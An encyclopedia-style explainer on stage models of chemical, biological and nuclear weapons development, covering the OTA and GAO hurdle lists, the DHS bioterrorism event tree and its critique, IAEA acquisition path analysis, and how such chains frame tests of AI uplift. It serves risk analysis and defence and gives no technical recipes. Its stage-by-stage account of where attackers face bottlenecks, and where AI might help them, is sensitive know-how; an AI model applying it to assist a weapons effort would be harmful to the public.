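# Stage models of weapons development, from idea to delivery, and where AI could help

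## What is a stage model of weapons development?

A stage model of weapons development describes the making of a weapon as a set of steps that an actor must complete, usually in order. Such models are also called biorisk chains, threat chains, kill chains or development cycles. Analysts of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons used them long before there were concerns about chatbots, and AI companies and governments now use them to judge whether artificial intelligence makes these weapons easier to build. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on how European law should treat an AI model for protein design, calls the biorisk chain a tool for illustrating the steps that a malicious actor must successfully complete. If a step is necessary and the actor fails at it, the whole effort fails even if the other steps succeed, so a defender does not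 need to block every step.

### The generic chain

Most versions include some form of the six stages below. "Agent" here means the pathogen, toxin or chemical that does the harm, not software.

- Choosing an agent and a target. The actor settles what to use, against whom and for what purpose. This can be as vague as deciding to seek a biological weapon at all, or as specific as picking the type and the target, as Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, points out. The barrier is mainly information, including the ability to tell good information from bad.
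- Acquisition means obtaining the starting material, along with the equipment to work on it. The barrier is materials, which laws, licences and suppliers' checks restrict. Purchases also leave records, so secrecy matters from this point on. (Some authors use "acquisition" for the whole effort to get a weapon.)
- Production is making the agent, or weapons-usable nuclear material, in the amount needed. Skill is the usual barrier for a small group. As the scale grows, organisation becomes one too.
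- Formulation puts the agent into a form that stays stable and that someone can use. This again takes skill, often of a different kind from the skill that produced the agent.
- Weaponization joins the prepared agent or material to a means of delivery. It brings engineering into what was a laboratory project, and people with different training have to work together.
- Dissemination, also called delivery or release, is the use of the weapon on a target. It takes practical skill and above all continued secrecy: once an actor has a prepared agent, Batalis writes, the main safeguard left is for police or intelligence services to learn of the plot in time.

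The process can be divided into more or fewer stages. Batalis combines production, formulation and weaponization into one step, "physical handling", and her main division is between a planning phase, done on paper or on a screen, and a physical phase. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises an older chain that starts earlier, with a malicious or misguided intention, and follows the idea as it becomes biological data and then a living organism. Secrecy and organisation are hard to place in any of these models because the actor needs them throughout.

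### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The six stages fit biological weapons best. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in 1993 by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research body of the US Congress, compared nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its comparison still explains why a single sequence of stages does not fit all three.

Chemical weapons go through the same stages in the same order, but the main barriers are different. Trained chemists and published knowledge were already plentiful in 1993. The constraints were controlled starting chemicals, some of the production work and the steps after production. OTA described making the agent as several steps removed from a usable weapon, because a state still had to design munitions, fill them and match them to a delivery system.

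For most countries, the greatest single obstacle to building nuclear weapons was obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and a larger clandestine programme 10 to 50 times that. It estimated that a chemical arsenal of military size would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a large biological one perhaps less than $10 million. These figures are old and describe state programmes, but the gap between them matters more than the exact amounts. Acquisition and production take up most of a nuclear programme's budget, and nuclear weapons have no close equivalent to the formulation stage.

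Weapons also differ in how much harm a partly successful programme can do. The harm from a chemical or biological weapon is roughly proportional to the amount of agent released, so a botched programme can still kill people. A nuclear device produces no nuclear yield unless its builders meet several conditions at once.

A recent AI study shows how much the chains can differ. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked volunteers to write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Their chemical and biological chain is much like the generic one, but adds protection of the attacker and evasion of defences at the end. Their radiological chain drops weaponization. Their nuclear chain covers getting the material, transporting it, crossing a border with it and staying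 safe. It leaves out production and detonation because the scenario concerned a black-market smuggler. This chain is a pathway, meaning one route through the stages for one kind of actor and one kind of weapon, and not a general account of how nuclear weapons are developed.

### What the models are for

Inspectors use stage models to decide where to look for traces of a weapons programme, which the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called signatures. Producing nuclear material leaves the most traces, yet foreign intelligence missed a large part of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Chemical weapons production is harder to spot because there were hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities, and many had equipment with both civilian and military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has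 a formal method for mapping a state's possible routes to a nuclear weapon.

Risk analysts use the stages to estimate how likely an attack is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, starts with the number of people who have a given level of training. The next stages are the share of them who could make a virus, the share who would try in a given year, the share the authorities would stop, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Several of these stages, such as the authorities stopping an attack, are not steps that the attacker takes.

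A third group uses stage models to decide where to place defences. OTA's rule was that steps that are slow or difficult without outside help make good control points, and steps that rely on common equipment make poor ones. Batalis similarly attaches policies to each step in her chain: better detection and attribution to discourage people at the idea stage, limits on AI models during planning, checks on buyers of sensitive materials, and public health preparedness in case everything else fails. She also maps laboratory accidents, and finds that some safeguards work against both accidents and deliberate attacks while others work against only one.

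The newest use of stage models is deciding what to test in an AI system. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) built a scheme for bacterial weapons with 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, then collected 1,361 questions that an attacker might ask a model. They withheld the ordered task list from the public because it was too close to a blueprint. They criticized earlier tests because their questions were scattered. A model could fail three quarters of a question set and seem safe, even though its correct answers added up to fairly complete instructions for one task.

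A model made for one of these purposes can mislead when used for another. An inspector's chain is organised around what is visible, so it can understate a stage that leaves little trace, even if that stage is hard or AI is likely to help with it. A testing scheme can make a stage look harder than it is by dividing it into more tasks. Ackerman and colleagues list 24 tasks under acquisition and 10 under weaponization. These counts reflect how finely the experts divided the work, so they don't show that acquisition is more than twice as hard.

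Test scores alone can't show how much AI raises the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, converts scores into risk as an illustration. He used an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. He treated their accuracy scores as chances of success and combined them, which gave an overall chance of 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. Assuming a toll of 100,000 deaths, he calculated 1,200 additional expected deaths per scenario. Walsh cautions that developing a plan is distinct from carrying it out, and nobody in the experiment made anything, so the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of deaths. Righetti's report uses case histories, expert judgement and forecasts to connect test scores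 to risk. He limits the result to one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and writes that anthrax and state programmes need separate analyses.

### A list, a sequence or a calculation

Much of this confusion has a simple source. The same row of boxes and arrows can stand for three different claims.

A stage model may be just a list of tasks that somebody has to do. Even then, not every task is always required. The experts whom Ackerman and colleagues consulted separated tasks essential to an attack from those that only improve its chances, and many tasks applied only to certain agents, aims or routes.

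A stage model may describe a sequence in time, which is a stronger claim and often a false one. Batalis presents the steps in a straight line but warns that the real process backtracks, repeats steps or changes their order. Ackerman and colleagues found so many feedback loops and alternative routes that they replaced the word "chain" with "schema". For example, the choice of agent can determine the choice of target, or the reverse.

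A stage model may instead be a probability calculation, which gives each step a chance of success and combines those chances by some rule. Walsh multiplies them, so the order of the steps does not affect the result. The result can be wrong if the model leaves out a step, if the actor could get around a step by another route, or if success at one step changes the odds at the next.

The distinction affects arguments about AI. If someone at the very start of a plot asks a chatbot how past attackers released an agent, the answer counts as help with delivery in a task list, but as help with planning in Batalis's scheme, because she counts all information-gathering as planning, whatever stage the information is for. Two analysts could therefore agree on the facts of a conversation and still disagree about whether AI "assists delivery."

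### Who is attempting it

How hard each stage is depends on who attempts it. Actors are usually divided into lone individuals, small groups, large organisations and states. A lone individual has no accomplices who might talk, but has to supply every skill alone. A large organisation can recruit specialists and buy equipment through front companies, but more people then know about the plan. States have money, facilities and legal cover, though their programmes vary widely in size. Most past state biological programmes had fewer than a hundred staff, while the Soviet one employed tens of thousands. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that AI testing should reflect these differences, because the danger with a small cell is that a model helps it to obtain and use any agent at all, while with a state the danger lies more in industrial scale or new agents.

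Size is only a rough guide to ability, so some authors sort people by training instead. Righetti uses three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology (about 150,000 by his count), people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (some 20 million), and everyone else. Gupta and colleagues recruited mostly people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

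Most chains also start with an actor who has already decided to go ahead. In *Revolution or Evolution*, a study based on a survey of weapons experts, interviews and a workshop, Bajema and Zarka (2025) object that the debate about AI and biology focuses on capability and neglects intent. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get, use and control, and few non-state groups have moved from interest in biological weapons to action. This is a fair objection to any forecast that judges danger only by the steps completed. Ackerman and colleagues partly address it by making the decision to seek a biological weapon their first category, reasoning that access to a capable AI model might itself give a hesitant actor confidence.

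### Uplift, tacit knowledge and bottlenecks

Uplift is how much better an actor performs with AI than with other available tools. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Definitions vary, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, without specifying a baseline. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and describe AI's help to experts as "raising the ceiling."

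Uplift can also vary by stage and by tool. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) places chatbots' help mostly at the idea stage and in the informational side of production. It assigns biological design tools to the enhancement of an agent, and automated laboratories to acquisition and formulation. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins and other biological parts.

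Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong before any instrument confirms it. It is the main reason information alone may not get a novice through the physical stages. An explainer from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Batalis works, says that completing the process takes both information and laboratory experience. Sources disagree about how large this barrier still is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, finds that AI systems can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for example by troubleshooting over live video. It also reports that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls tacit knowledge a significant barrier for non-experts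 but cites an analysis that considers the barrier overstated.

A bottleneck is the stage with the lowest chance of success. If an actor has one chance in a hundred of producing an agent, even perfect planning cannot raise the overall chance above one in a hundred. Modest uplift at the bottleneck may therefore matter much more than large uplift at an easy stage. Where the bottleneck lies depends on the weapon and the actor. For most states seeking a nuclear weapon in 1993, it was obtaining the nuclear material. For a student with one biology course, it is more likely to be the laboratory work, and for a trained virologist it may be neither of these.

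## How did analysts model terrorist acquisition before AI?

Analysts who studied how terrorists might acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons ("acquire" here means the whole effort) worked mainly with lists of technical hurdles. Researchers and auditors working for the US Congress wrote influential lists in the 1990s to help decide what to control and what to fund. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) turned a list of stages into a calculation with thousands of probabilities. This led to a dispute over whether analysts can assign fixed probabilities to choices that a thinking opponent has not yet made.

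### Lists of hurdles

OTA's 1993 study dealt with states, but auditors later used it as a technical reference on terrorism. Its central table lists hurdles without putting them in sequence: materials, trained people, design knowledge, equipment, plant and cost, with a separate group for weaponization. Only the chapters put steps in order. The biological chapter runs from acquiring a capability through large-scale production and stabilisation to integration with delivery systems.

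A nuclear programme's main obstacle was the material, but OTA thought a biological programme's main difficulty came later, in keeping the agent potent through storage and delivery. It considered biological agents easier to produce than chemical ones. Its judgement also assumed that the user was an army seeking a predictable effect on a chosen target, which takes far more engineering than an uncontrolled release.

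The study served export control and treaty monitoring. Two of its observations complicate the idea of a simple chain. A government hiding a chemical programme may have to give up the easiest production routes because inspectors know them, so secrecy can make other stages harder. OTA also warned inspectors against watching only one chokepoint, however crucial, because a cheater could then concentrate on defeating that one check.

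Terrorism became a central concern later in the decade. In *America's Achilles' Heel* (1998), Falkenrath, Newman and Thayer examined the covert delivery of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons by terrorists or hostile governments. Most analysts at the time assumed that the main danger was military use by states. The change in focus matters most for delivery, the last stage. OTA had given much of its attention to missiles and aircraft, and controls on those do little against an attacker who needs neither. The book's policy proposals therefore focused on intelligence before an attack and on managing the consequences afterwards. *Countering Terrorism*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, noted that the government had already acted on many of these proposals.

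The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, drew an explicit chain for terrorists in *Combating Terrorism* (1999). It considered only groups with no state-built weapon and no access to a state laboratory, and it gave them five steps:

- acquire precursor chemicals or a virulent seed culture;
- make the chemical agent or grow the biological one;
- process it into a form suitable for dissemination;
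- improvise a delivery device;
- disseminate the agent.

GAO marked exceptions on its diagram. The second step can be skipped for chemicals that industry already makes, and the third for some chemical agents, so the five boxes represented several pathways.

GAO's experts thought the hardest step depended on the agent. They rated the right strains and precursors as very difficult to obtain, and thought processing a biological agent took more specialised knowledge than growing it. Each further step also gave a group another chance to injure itself or attract the police. These judgements assumed an attack causing at least 1,000 casualties, a threshold GAO took from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which called it arbitrary. GAO found that less skilled groups could make a cruder weapon but were less likely to cause that many casualties.

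Some of these experts had worked in the American, British or Soviet weapons programmes, but those programmes supplied much of what a small group lacks. GAO also had few terrorist cases against which to check the experts' judgement.

GAO used the chain to criticise how agencies were spending money on bioterrorism. HHS had raised its bioterrorism spending from $7 million in 1996 to about $160 million in 1999, and GAO objected that agencies were starting such programmes without first ranking the threats by likelihood. GAO asked the FBI for a formal assessment of the agents that domestic terrorists were most likely to use and for a national risk assessment that would not rest on worst cases alone.

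### How the event tree worked

A presidential directive of April 2004 ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defence. In 2006, DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment with the contractor Battelle. DHS classified the document, and much of what the public knows about how the assessment worked comes from a 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies.

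DHS took its method from nuclear safety, where engineers had used event trees since the 1970s to estimate how a reactor might fail. An event tree starts from a single point, the root. At each event the tree splits into branches, one for each possible outcome, and every branch has a probability that may depend on what happened earlier. A full route from the root to an end point is a scenario. The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities along its route, and an agent's risk is the sum, over all its scenarios, of probability times harm:

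P(scenario) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, with each p conditional on the earlier outcomes

Risk(agent) = Σ P(scenario) × consequences(scenario)

The DHS tree had 17 stages in six phases. The first phase, selection, covered how often a group attempts attacks, then its choice of target, agent and mode of dissemination. The attacker chose the mode of dissemination at stage four, before obtaining anything. The remaining phases were acquisition, production and processing (which included formulation), transport and storage, the attack itself, and the response. Five of the stages gave the defender a chance to interrupt or detect the plot, and the attacker determined the outcomes of the other twelve.

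The number of routes through such a tree grows quickly, from 896 for four attack frequencies, eight kinds of target and 28 agents to a maximum of about a billion by the seventeenth stage. Many routes end early because the group fails to make the agent or the authorities intervene. The trees that DHS solved had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios per agent.

The National Research Council described the calculation roughly as follows.

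1. DHS took one agent at a time and set the probability of its selection to 1.
2. Experts, most of them from Battelle, had supplied a range of probabilities for each branch. The software drew one value from each range to make a complete tree.
3. At every end point it attached a distribution of deaths, weighted by the probability of reaching that point.
4. It repeated this 500 times and recorded the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
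5. DHS then merged the 28 results, using the estimated probability that terrorists would choose each agent, and divided everything by the total so that the average risks added up to 1.

For a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. At 30,000 deaths, one such scenario adds 0.000003 expected deaths. Analysts ranked agents by adding up thousands of contributions of this size for each one.

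The tree recorded what the group did at each stage and whether anyone stopped it. A separate model then estimated how much agent the group would release by multiplying a target quantity by five factors, which covered steps such as production, processing and storage. The calculation could therefore represent a stage that went badly without failing outright, which a chain of yes-or-no steps cannot do.

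### An adversary who chooses

The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was to how DHS treated the attacker's twelve stages. A terrorist group, unlike a reactor valve that fails without choosing when, looks at the defences and picks the target, agent and method that suit its aims. DHS had asked experts for the probability of each choice and used their answers as inputs, but the committee thought the analysis itself should produce those probabilities.

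Suppose an attack with agent X would kill 1,000 people and one with agent Y would kill 900, and experts give an 80% chance that attackers will choose X and a 20% chance that they will choose Y. The expected toll is 980. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the toll from X to 100. If the odds stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 260, and the vaccine appears to save 720 lives. But a group that wants to kill as many people as possible would choose X before the vaccine and Y after it, so the toll would fall from 1,000 to 900, and the vaccine would save 100 lives.

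Five committee members made the case to a wider audience in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined the same method being used before September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as the weapon, and the product would have looked negligible even after being multiplied by the number of deaths. The analogy proves less than it seems to, because any attack becomes improbable when described in enough detail, but an event tree adds the probabilities of all the versions together. The method goes wrong when experts spread their probabilities over options that the attacker would reject, or leave them unchanged after the defences change.

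The National Research Council proposed three kinds of model in which the attacker decides.

A decision tree keeps most of the DHS structure but replaces the attacker's chance events with choices. At each choice, the model takes the branch with the highest expected damage. The defender's actions remain chance events because the attacker cannot be sure of them.

The second proposal was an optimisation in three moves. The government chooses a set of defences d, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack a, and the government then limits the harm with whatever response m its earlier spending has made possible. With D for expected damage and R for the reduction that the response achieves, the problem is:

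min over d, max over a, min over m of [ D(d, a) − R(d, a, m) ]

Both sides have limited money and technology. The result is a list of defences to buy, whereas the event tree produced a ranking of agents.

The third proposal, a game-theoretic model, treats both sides as players and the damage from each pair of choices as random. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. It is cheap and good at exposing what planners have overlooked, but it can't show how to divide a budget between defences.

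In its review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) rejected much of this. It replied that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving any odds, so the odds already reflected an intelligent adversary. It also criticised the alternatives. A model in which the attacker always maximises damage, it argued, assumes that the attacker knows which early choices lead to the worst outcome, which the US government could not always predict after a decade of modelling. Such a model would also need data on what terrorists expect an attack to achieve, and DHS had none. DHS added that it had run a simpler decision analysis alongside the event tree, and that the analysis had confirmed 75 to 80% of the priorities.

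DHS had the stronger argument about what attackers know. A group that misjudges its own skill at production or dissemination will not choose as an optimiser would, and the committee itself called its approach conservative. But probabilities fixed in advance, even by well-informed experts, cannot show how attackers would respond to a new vaccine or detector, and the 2004 directive had called for the assessments in order to guide such investments. In 2008 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, called the DHS process a significant computational advance but held that the central questions were the intentions and capabilities of real adversaries. A model of an ideal attacker does not answer those questions either.

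### Errors and false precision

Some of the committee's other criticisms apply to any staged calculation, including one about repeat attacks. If a group that has succeeded once evades the authorities before each further attack with probability λ, the expected total number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The National Research Council found that the formula in the 2006 document gave 1.25 and that Battelle's later replacement gave 91. Because the model multiplied deaths by this number, an error in it could change the result about tenfold in either direction. DHS admitted to one mathematical mistake in the whole assessment and maintained that it had not affected the results.

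Dividing by the total risk did more lasting damage to the assessment's usefulness. If better detection and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no figure in the ranking would change. DHS answered that its leaders and the White House had asked for relative risk, and that the step was trivial to remove. Both statements may be true, but no one can tell from a ranking of agents whether biological defence deserves more money than another programme.

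The committee also wanted fewer stages. It called the five covering where and how production and processing took place a somewhat artificial taxonomy, and suggested merging some of them. It acknowledged that the detail might help investigators tie each small step to a technical capability, and so to intelligence about what a group had already done. But a finer division also makes more work for risk analysts, who have to find a probability for every branch.

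### What the department did next

DHS kept the assessment and promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. It said it had already adopted several from the committee's interim report, and it planned work on decision models starting in the 2009 budget year. The 2008 edition still reported relative risk, using a revised method. Parnell and colleagues judged that nothing in that edition would have changed the committee's findings.

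The programme also grew. The committee had advised against extending the method in its existing form to chemical and radioactive threats, but a 2007 presidential directive called for an assessment of all of them together. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) reports that DHS had produced seven terrorism risk assessments by June 2011. In 2006 HHS had seen only a finished draft, but by 2011 standing groups from several agencies met to examine the modelling results, and a separate group from the intelligence agencies reviewed the threat data. DHS still had no written procedures for any of this.

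Planners made limited use of the results. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments of various kinds since 2004, and that they had directly informed 2 of 12 response plans.

The assessment was used more steadily to guide laboratory research. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) reports that DHS's biodefence laboratory chose its projects largely from gaps the assessment had exposed, giving priority to facts that were highly uncertain and had a large effect on the estimated harm. By then DHS had used the laboratory's results to update its data on eight agents. An event tree is better suited to this use than to forecasting, because an analyst can learn which unknown biological fact most affects the estimated harm without predicting what a terrorist will choose.

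### Counting past plots

Analysts can check expert opinion against records of real plots. The University of Maryland has a database of incidents involving non-state actors and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, in which coders record how far each plot got. In principle, the share of plots that pass from one stage to the next gives an observed success rate for each step.

The plots missing from such records are not a random sample. Suppose that of 100 plots, 80 stop in planning, 15 stop after the group has obtained material, and 5 end in an attack. If outsiders learn of 10% of the first set, 40% of the second and all of the attacks, the database holds 8, 6 and 5 cases. More than a quarter of the recorded plots then end in an attack, compared with 5% of all plots. Heavy police infiltration of plots at an early stage would bias the records the other way.

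When police stop a group during acquisition, the coder can record that stage, but nobody learns whether the group could have managed production. Treating the case as a technical failure would make production look harder than it is. Even the last stage can go unrecorded, because disease outbreaks also occur naturally and, as OTA pointed out, the use of a biological weapon can be difficult to verify.

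The furthest stage a plot reached is also a poor measure of how well the group performed. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars to keep people from voting in a local election, making 751 people ill and killing no one. An analyst coding plots by stage would place them at the final stage, together with Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed twelve people even though its agent was of poor quality. The Oregon attack would have fallen short of GAO's threshold of 1,000 casualties, so an analyst estimating the odds of a mass-casualty attack could not simply count it as a success.

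Parnell and colleagues attributed analysts' lack of data to the rarity of attacks. With so few cases, incident counts are better for testing a model than for setting its probabilities. If a model's chain of stages makes an attack like the one in Oregon practically impossible, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

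## How does the IAEA map a state's paths to nuclear material?

The IAEA works out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon, given the state's plants and skills, and then spreads its checks over those routes. Unlike DHS, it does not estimate what an adversary will choose. The Agency calls its method acquisition path analysis, where "acquisition" includes processing the material, a step that falls under production in the generic chain.

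### From declared plants to the whole state

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which puts all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, or checks that none of it goes into weapons. The standard text dates from 1971. For two decades, inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, so a government with a secret plant elsewhere could pass every inspection. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, attributes the later move beyond declared facilities to the failure to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the early 1990s.

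According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Agency's Board of Governors decided in 1995 that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what a state declares. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where it should be, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors cannot establish completeness by visiting only the places the state lists. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more locations.

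The Agency also wanted to move away from checklists. Since the late 1980s, its Safeguards Criteria had specified how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant. These Criteria were already based on path analysis. Analysts had worked out how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, and had set a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection depending on the material and the inspection. But the Criteria listed only the activities, and inspectors concentrated on completing the list. The workload was also growing without a matching rise in resources. In the five years before 2014, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 14% and the Agency took on 136 more facilities and other locations.

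Since 2004 the Agency has used the term State-level concept for its alternative, which is to plan safeguards by considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the limits of its safeguards agreement. For every state with a comprehensive agreement, the Agency has the same three aims:

- to detect any diversion of declared material from declared sites;
- to detect undeclared production or processing at those sites;
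- to detect undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

A few states have agreements that cover only certain items or facilities. The Agency does a narrower diversion path analysis for these states, because it has no mandate to look for hidden plants there.

### From paths to inspections

A state evaluation group, a team of IAEA staff assigned to one state, starts by identifying the technically plausible paths. A state can complete any step on a path in one of four ways: diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, running an undeclared plant, or importing material without reporting it. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. On one path, the state would divert material from the plant, misuse the reactor, and carry out two other steps at undeclared sites to obtain separated plutonium.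 Neither declared facility produces weapons material in its normal work, so an inspector who looked at each separately could miss the connection.

In *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper for a Russian-American expert dialogue, Bytchkov and Cooley call a path plausible if the state could use it to obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the Agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

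The group then sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting diversion from the conversion plant or detecting misuse of the reactor. The three general aims are the same for every state, but the technical objectives depend on the state's nuclear industry. The group gives an objective higher priority if its step is on a short path, involves material close to weapons use, or is part of many paths. It also considers whether the Agency can detect the step. The Agency does not have to cover every step equally.

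Finally, the group chooses safeguards measures. For declared material, these include checking the accounts, inspecting the plant and verifying its design. For hidden steps, they include open-source information, satellite images and, where the Additional Protocol applies, visits to other locations. The group tries to find more than one measure for each objective so that it can compare costs. An annual plan then sets what inspectors do and how often. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals.

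### Why the map stops at the material

Every path ends when the state has nuclear material suitable for a weapon. The IAEA states that the analysis does not cover weaponization, and it does not cover delivery either, because the agreements give the Agency the job of verifying nuclear material. The length of a path therefore does not estimate the time to a working bomb. A state might have done its design work in advance, or might still need years for it. Project-network models, which treat a whole weapons programme as a schedule of linked tasks, cover that later work.

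The mathematics doesn't require the map to stop at nuclear material. In *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) tried to extend it to finished weapons. At a workshop in Italy in 2014, participants considered an imaginary treaty that limited two nuclear-armed states to 500 deployed warheads each, and looked for ways to cheat. In one example, a state loaded warheads from its declared reserve onto declared reserve aircraft, which raised its deployed total to 660 without a secret plant or new material.

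The exercise also exposed problems that inspectors of civilian material don't have. Warheads have no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. Activities that would be warning signs in a state without nuclear weapons are routine in a state that has them, and secrecy makes it hard to confirm that an object is a warhead.

### The formal version

The Agency's procedure originally relied mainly on expert judgement. Listner, Niemeyer, Canty and Stein, most of them at the Jülich research centre in Germany, developed a mathematical version with three stages: network modelling, network analysis and strategic assessment.

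The network is a graph in which each node is a form of nuclear material and each edge is a process for turning one form into another or for acquiring material. Analysts start from the Agency's general catalogue of materials and processes and delete whatever does not apply to the state. If a state has no enrichment plant, for example, they remove the edge for misusing one, but they keep the edge for a clandestine enrichment plant in every state's graph.

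Experts grade each edge from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The edge's weight w is the average of the three grades, and the length l of a path is the sum of its weights:

l(path) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A lower total therefore means a more attractive path. In the second stage, software finds all the paths by depth-first search. It follows one route to the end, goes back to the last fork and takes the next branch, until no branches remain. It also keeps the unattractive paths, because a state might prefer one of them if inspectors watch the more attractive ones closely.

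This invented example has a starting point, two intermediate materials, X and Y, and a final weapons-usable material, W. The grades are made up and do not rank real routes.

| Step | Process | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to X | Diversion | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| X to Y | Misuse of a declared plant | 1, 2, 0 | 1 |
| X to Y | Undeclared plant | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Start to Y | Undeclared import | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
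| Y to W | Undeclared plant | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |

The search finds three paths:

- The misuse path runs from diversion through the declared plant to the final undeclared plant. Its length is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
- The import path skips X. Its length is 3 + 2 = 5.
- The two-plant path starts with diversion and uses undeclared plants for both later steps. Its length is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

The misuse path ranks first even though the import path has fewer steps. If the state had no declared plant to misuse, the import path would rank first. All three paths end with the step from Y to W, so an inspector who could reliably detect that step would cover all three.

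The ranking depends on how analysts divide the work, which is a weakness of stage models in general. Suppose they split undeclared import into buying the material and smuggling it in, and grade each at 3. The import path's score then rises from 5 to 8, and the path drops from second place to last, although nothing about the state has changed.

### Adding the inspectors

The third stage treats the state and the inspectors as players in a game. The National Research Council's committee had wanted the same approach for bioterrorism. The state can comply or follow any one of the paths, and the inspectors can choose any combination of technical objectives. Each objective has a probability β that inspectors pursuing it will miss an activity at a particular step, and the model multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that they miss the entire path.

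In this model the state's gain from an undetected path is d = l₁/l, where l₁ is the length of the most attractive path and l the length of the path in question. If b is the loss from getting caught, the state can expect

dβ − b(1 − β)

from that path. A state that complies gets zero, less any harm it expects from false alarms.

In the example, the gains are 1 for the misuse path, 4/5 for the import path and 4/6 for the two-plant path. Let b be 1, and ignore false alarms. Suppose the inspectors watch only the declared sites, missing diversion half the time and misuse 40% of the time. They miss the misuse path with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the state's expected payoff from it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The expected payoff from the two-plant path is about −0.17. The import path is unwatched, so its expected payoff is the full 0.8, and a state that maximizes its expected payoff would choose it.

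If the inspectors also have a 60% chance of discovering the undeclared plant at the last step, the import path is worth 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.28 to the state. The other two paths are worth even less, so the state does best by complying.

Listner and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. They score the outcome's effectiveness from 0%, meaning certain violation with no chance of detection, to 100%, meaning compliance with almost no false alarms. Analysts can repeat the calculation with different budgets to find the cheapest set of objectives that reaches a given score. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) applies all three stages to a hypothetical state.

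### The number nobody knows

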